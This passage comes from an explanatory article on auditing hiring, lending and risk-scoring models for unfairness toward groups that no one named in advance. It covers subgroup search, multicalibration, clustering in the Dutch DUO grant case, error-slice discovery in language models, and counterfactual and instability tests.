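For Black women in the example, the score is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Weighting by size keeps the auditor from pursuing chance differences in tiny groups, but it also gives little weight to the complete exclusion of a small minority. If the model accepts half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1% of them, the score is only 0.005. A gap of two percentage points for a group that makes up a quarter of applicants gets the same score.

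To find the group with the highest score, the auditor trains a second model to predict the first model's decisions from the applicants' traits. Suppose the first model accepts half of all applicants, and the second predicts its decisions correctly 60% of the time. Kearns and colleagues prove that either the applicants the second model predicts will be rejected or those it predicts will be accepted must have an unfairness score of at least 0.05. A group has that score if, for example, it contains half the applicants and its acceptance rate is 10 percentage points below average. If no model of the chosen kind can predict the decisions better than guessing, no group that such a model can pick out has a large score.

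The number of people this requires grows with the number of traits, but much more slowly than the number of groups does. Similarly, in the Bonferroni example, going from one test to 9,920 raised the required sample less than fourfold. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can always find the worst-treated group, even if every group is a simple combination of yes-or-no traits. Ordinary learning methods often succeed in practice, but failing to find a disadvantaged group does not prove that none exists.

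Kearns and colleagues built their groups only from protected characteristics, but an auditor looking for unnamed groups has to add other traits. If those traits include the first model's own inputs, the second model may just relearn the first. At a hospital that hires nurses, for example, the worst-treated group would be people without a nursing licence. The auditor can avoid this by using the same method to compare mistakes, such as how often the first model rejects people in each group who would have done the job well. This works only if the auditor knows how those people would have done.

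A developer can also use the search during training. In each round, one algorithm finds the group the model treats worst, and another adjusts the model to reduce the unfairness to that group. Kearns and colleagues tried this on data about 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime and building groups from 18 mostly racial measures. The most accurate model was wrong about 12% of the time. Removing all the unfairness the search could find raised the error rate to about 21%, with many possible trade-offs between accuracy and fairness in between. In a follow-up on four datasets, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), they found that models trained to be fair on single characteristics could still be substantially unfair to groups defined by combinations of them.

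Recent audits of language models often examine such combinations, but many probably overstate what they find. Suppose a model accepts 50% of urban men, and being a woman or living in the countryside each lowers the rate by five points. It then accepts 40% of rural women, 10 points fewer than urban men. Because this gap is larger than the gap for either trait alone, many audits would report a special bias against rural women, even though the model has only added two separate penalties. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) first estimate each trait's separate effect, then test whether a group's result differs from the sum of those effects by more than chance would explain. They conclude that separate effects can explain much of the reported bias against combinations, but that a small part remains.

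A rural woman loses the same 10 points either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. The cause also matters in EU law because, under *Parris*, a claimant cannot combine two grounds if neither is enough by itself. She might be able to sue over a separate penalty for women, but not over one that appears only when two traits combine.

A language model may also decline to answer, which leaves the auditor with little to compare. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models tested usually chose "unknown" when a question did not contain enough information. That was the correct answer, but the few other answers were only weak evidence of whether the models treated groups equally.

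### Multicalibration

A scoring model can be right about a group on average and still be unfair to people within it. Suppose 1,000 people from one district apply for loans. Of the 200 with steady jobs, 90% would repay, and of the other 800, 40% would. A lender that gives everyone a score of 50% is calibrated for the district, because half of the applicants would repay. But if the cut-off is 60%, the lender rejects all of them, including the 200 applicants with steady jobs.

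Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed multicalibration to prevent this. The auditor chooses a large collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance $\alpha$. For every group $S$ in the collection and every score $v$, the model must satisfy

$$\left|\Pr(\text{good outcome} \mid \text{in } S,\ \text{score} = v) - v\right| \le \alpha$$

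apart from a small fraction of each group. If the collection includes people in the district with steady jobs, a score of 50% for them fails by 40 points.

To make the correction, an algorithm looks for a group and a score where the prediction is too far from the actual rate, moves those people's scores to that rate, and searches again. In the example, it would raise the 200 people to 90% and then lower the other 800 to 40%. Each correction makes the predictions more accurate, so the process must eventually stop. Multicalibration therefore loses almost no accuracy, whereas equalising error rates between the communities in the crime data reduced accuracy considerably.

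The groups do not have to involve race or sex. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider this an advantage, because giving people special treatment based on a sensitive trait can be illegal. They also acknowledge that multicalibration does not address unfair data.

Someone still has to list the groups, which companies find difficult. Meta uses a method that needs only a list of traits. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method trains a series of small decision trees on people's traits and the original model's scores. The trees find combinations of traits and scores where the predictions are wrong, and correct those predictions. The method repeats this until the predictions stop improving on data not used for training.

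On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the largest calibration error across a wide range of groups by 56% on average, compared with 12% for the next-best method. On credit-card defaults, the reduction was only 4%. For a short list of groups chosen in advance, MCGrad did about as well as a method that was given the list (54% against 51%). Meta has used MCGrad in hundreds of its own models, and in live tests of 27 of them, it beat the existing correction in 24.

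Those live tests measured how well the models predicted, so they don't show whether any group of people was better off. MCGrad also returns a corrected model but doesn't identify whose scores the old one got wrong. An auditor could find out by checking whose scores changed most. The outcome used for calibration matters too. One of the public datasets records whether lenders accepted mortgage applications, and a model calibrated to that outcome would reproduce the lenders' past decisions, including any unfair ones.

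Work on language models has mostly used multicalibration to predict whether an answer is correct. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied answers from Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning. They looked at computer-security answers that a predictor, already calibrated by topic, had rated 70–80% likely to be right. About 75% were right overall, as predicted, but only 50% were right when the written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 91% of the others.

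Adding groups based on features of the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, reduced the prediction error by 4.5% to 15% compared with using topics alone. These groups contain answers rather than people, and the researchers had to choose the features themselves by writing questions about the reasoning for another language model to answer.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that models trained mainly for English, such as Llama 3, have well-calibrated confidence only in English. An employer that trusted such a model's confidence when it read résumés in several languages could misjudge applicants who did not write in English, and an average over mostly English résumés would hide the problem.

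### Clusters of people and slices of errors

Clustering sorts people by similarity without a list of groups. Its clearest test on real decisions comes from the Netherlands, where the education agency DUO scored students to decide whose grants to investigate. Students who lived away from their parents could get a larger grant, and DUO wanted to catch those who falsely claimed to live away. From 2012 to 2023 it used a simple formula based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. A 21-year-old living seven kilometres from their parents' home was given a score of 66 if they were taking a basic vocational course, but 44 if they were at university.

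Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tried to find the disadvantaged students without data on ethnicity. Their algorithm starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the risk classifications vary most into two groups of similar students. It keeps a split only if both groups are large enough and one of them is classified as high risk at least as often as the cluster it came from. They formed the clusters using 80% of the students and tested them on the other 20%, with a Bonferroni correction. In simulations with no real bias, leaving out either the separate test data or the correction produced false findings.

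The algorithm divided 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Classified as high risk | 3% | 19% | 50% |
| Estimated to have a non-European background | 10% | 17% | 41% |

Students in the third cluster were mostly on vocational courses and lived close to their parents. The result matched an earlier audit that had used data on students' origins. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

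The clustering contributed less to this impressive match than it seems. It sorted students by the same three facts that DUO's formula used, so it was bound to find clusters with different scores, much as a search of the hospital's model would find people without a licence. The important discovery was that the third cluster contained so many students with a non-European background, and the researchers needed figures from the national statistics office to make it. Holstege and colleagues say that their tool cannot establish discrimination by itself and should be a starting point for human experts.

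Slice discovery applies a similar idea to a model's mistakes. It searches for error slices, which are groups of similar cases that the model gets wrong unusually often. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that the search needs data the model was not trained on, because a modern model may make almost no mistakes on its training data. An algorithm converts each case into a list of numbers that represents its content, then groups cases with similar lists. *AIA²* (2026) recommends using the model's behaviour as well as the content, because grouping by content alone ignores how the model performs and grouping by behaviour alone puts unrelated cases together.

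*CB-SLICE* (2026) builds its slices only from a model's mistakes, and recovers known problems in image datasets much more reliably than some earlier methods. One of those datasets, Waterbirds, shows birds against misleading backgrounds. Recovering known problems is a sensible test, but it gives less evidence of how many unknown problems a method would miss.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, simulated a search in which a person helps. They used Llama 3.1's internal numbers for online comments labelled for toxicity. The algorithm repeatedly selected a comment it could not classify with confidence and learned from the simulated person's answer about whether the comment belonged to the slice. For comments that readers disagreed with, it reached 86% accuracy after 250 answers, out of about 12,500 available. It identified comments about women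 or Christians more easily than comments that made readers sad, probably because comments about one group share more words. Groups that share no obvious vocabulary may therefore be the hardest to find.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) searches for types of text on which one language model does better than another. It found that larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and vernacular, among other things. An employer that switched to a smaller model might therefore want to check whether the new model does worse on résumés written in dialect, although predicting words is a different task from judging applicants.

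BehaviorBox has another language model describe each group of examples, and the researchers discard any group without a coherent description. This is a reasonable way to remove noise, but an audit that did the same could discard some of the groups that worry Wachter most, such as people whose photographs share a meaningless pattern of pixels.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) comes closer to a full audit of a language model's decisions. It clusters the inputs to suggest traits that might affect those decisions, then automatically creates test cases for each trait. To focus on hidden influences, it drops traits that the model gives as reasons, and it applies a Bonferroni correction when testing the rest. Auditors don't need to name traits beforehand, but the method is unlikely to suggest a trait that never appears in the inputs.

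### Tests that need no groups

An auditor can also start from individual decisions and look for groups afterwards, if at all. One test, which Bommasani and colleagues ran at pymetrics, counts the people whom every employer rejects. It would count someone with a career gap and someone with an unlucky game result in the same way. The auditor could then search for traits that the rejected people share.

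Another test measures how easily a decision changes for reasons unrelated to the applicant. The auditor retrains the model 20 times with different random settings, or gives a language model the same résumé with 20 versions of the prompt. If an applicant passes in a share $p$ of the versions, two versions chosen at random disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. This probability is 50% for an applicant who passes in 10 of the 20 versions and 9.5% for one who passes in 19.

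Rewording matters for language models because even the formatting of a prompt can drastically change their accuracy, as Tjuatja and Neubig note. A high rate of disagreement suggests that the employer's decision about that applicant is close to random. A low rate does not make the decision fair, since a screen that rejects everyone with a career gap also gives the same answer every time.

A counterfactual test is a paired audit of a single applicant, with one fact changed. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, one changed decision is enough to prove that the fact mattered for that person. The auditor can test many facts this way, but changing up to three of 20 facts at a time takes 1,350 altered copies of each applicant. Some will be absurd, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years' experience.

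Barach's version needs only two scores per decision because it changes all the listed protected traits and proxies at once. On the census data, reviewing the top-ranked 5% of decisions would have found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a review that selected people by group. But Barach counts candidates as harmed if the same change would reverse their rejection. The result therefore shows how the ranking could save reviewers time. It doesn't show that the ranking finds every unfair decision, and the method can't detect proxies missing from the list.

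### What the auditor needs to see

These methods need different kinds of access, and an outsider can seldom get all of them.

| Method | Data | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup search | Traits and decisions, plus outcomes to compare mistakes | None |
| Multicalibration | Traits, scores and outcomes | None to measure errors; control of the scores to correct them |
| Slice discovery | Inputs, outputs and known mistakes | Sometimes its internal numbers or probabilities |
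| Rejection across firms | The same people's results at many employers | None |
| Instability | A sample of applicants | Ability to retrain it or change the prompt |
| Counterfactual test | A sample of applicants | Ability to submit altered applications |

Outcomes are often the hardest data to get. DUO had checked the living arrangements of only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the audit, so Holstege and colleagues compared risk classifications instead of classification errors.

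An outsider who can only submit queries may also have to pay for each one. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a way to choose the most informative queries. The method needed fewer queries than random sampling to measure differences in a language model's accuracy between men's and women's biographies. This lowers the cost of measuring a gap between groups the auditor has already named, but finding an unnamed group would still require searching through many more possible groups.

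### Deciding which disparities are unjustified

Suppose a search of the hospital's hiring model finds three groups with very low acceptance rates: people without a nursing licence, people with a career gap, and people who applied from an old phone. All three differences in acceptance rate are large and remain statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, so the search gives the hospital no reason to treat the three groups differently from one another.

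To test further, the hospital could remove each feature, retrain the model and see how much worse it predicts who will do the job well. It would have to keep the licence requirement whatever the result, because nurses need a licence by law. If removing the phone made no difference, the hospital would have no good reason to use it. But if removing the career gap made the predictions slightly worse, no test could settle how many good nurses the hospital may turn away for a small gain in accuracy, so someone would have to decide.
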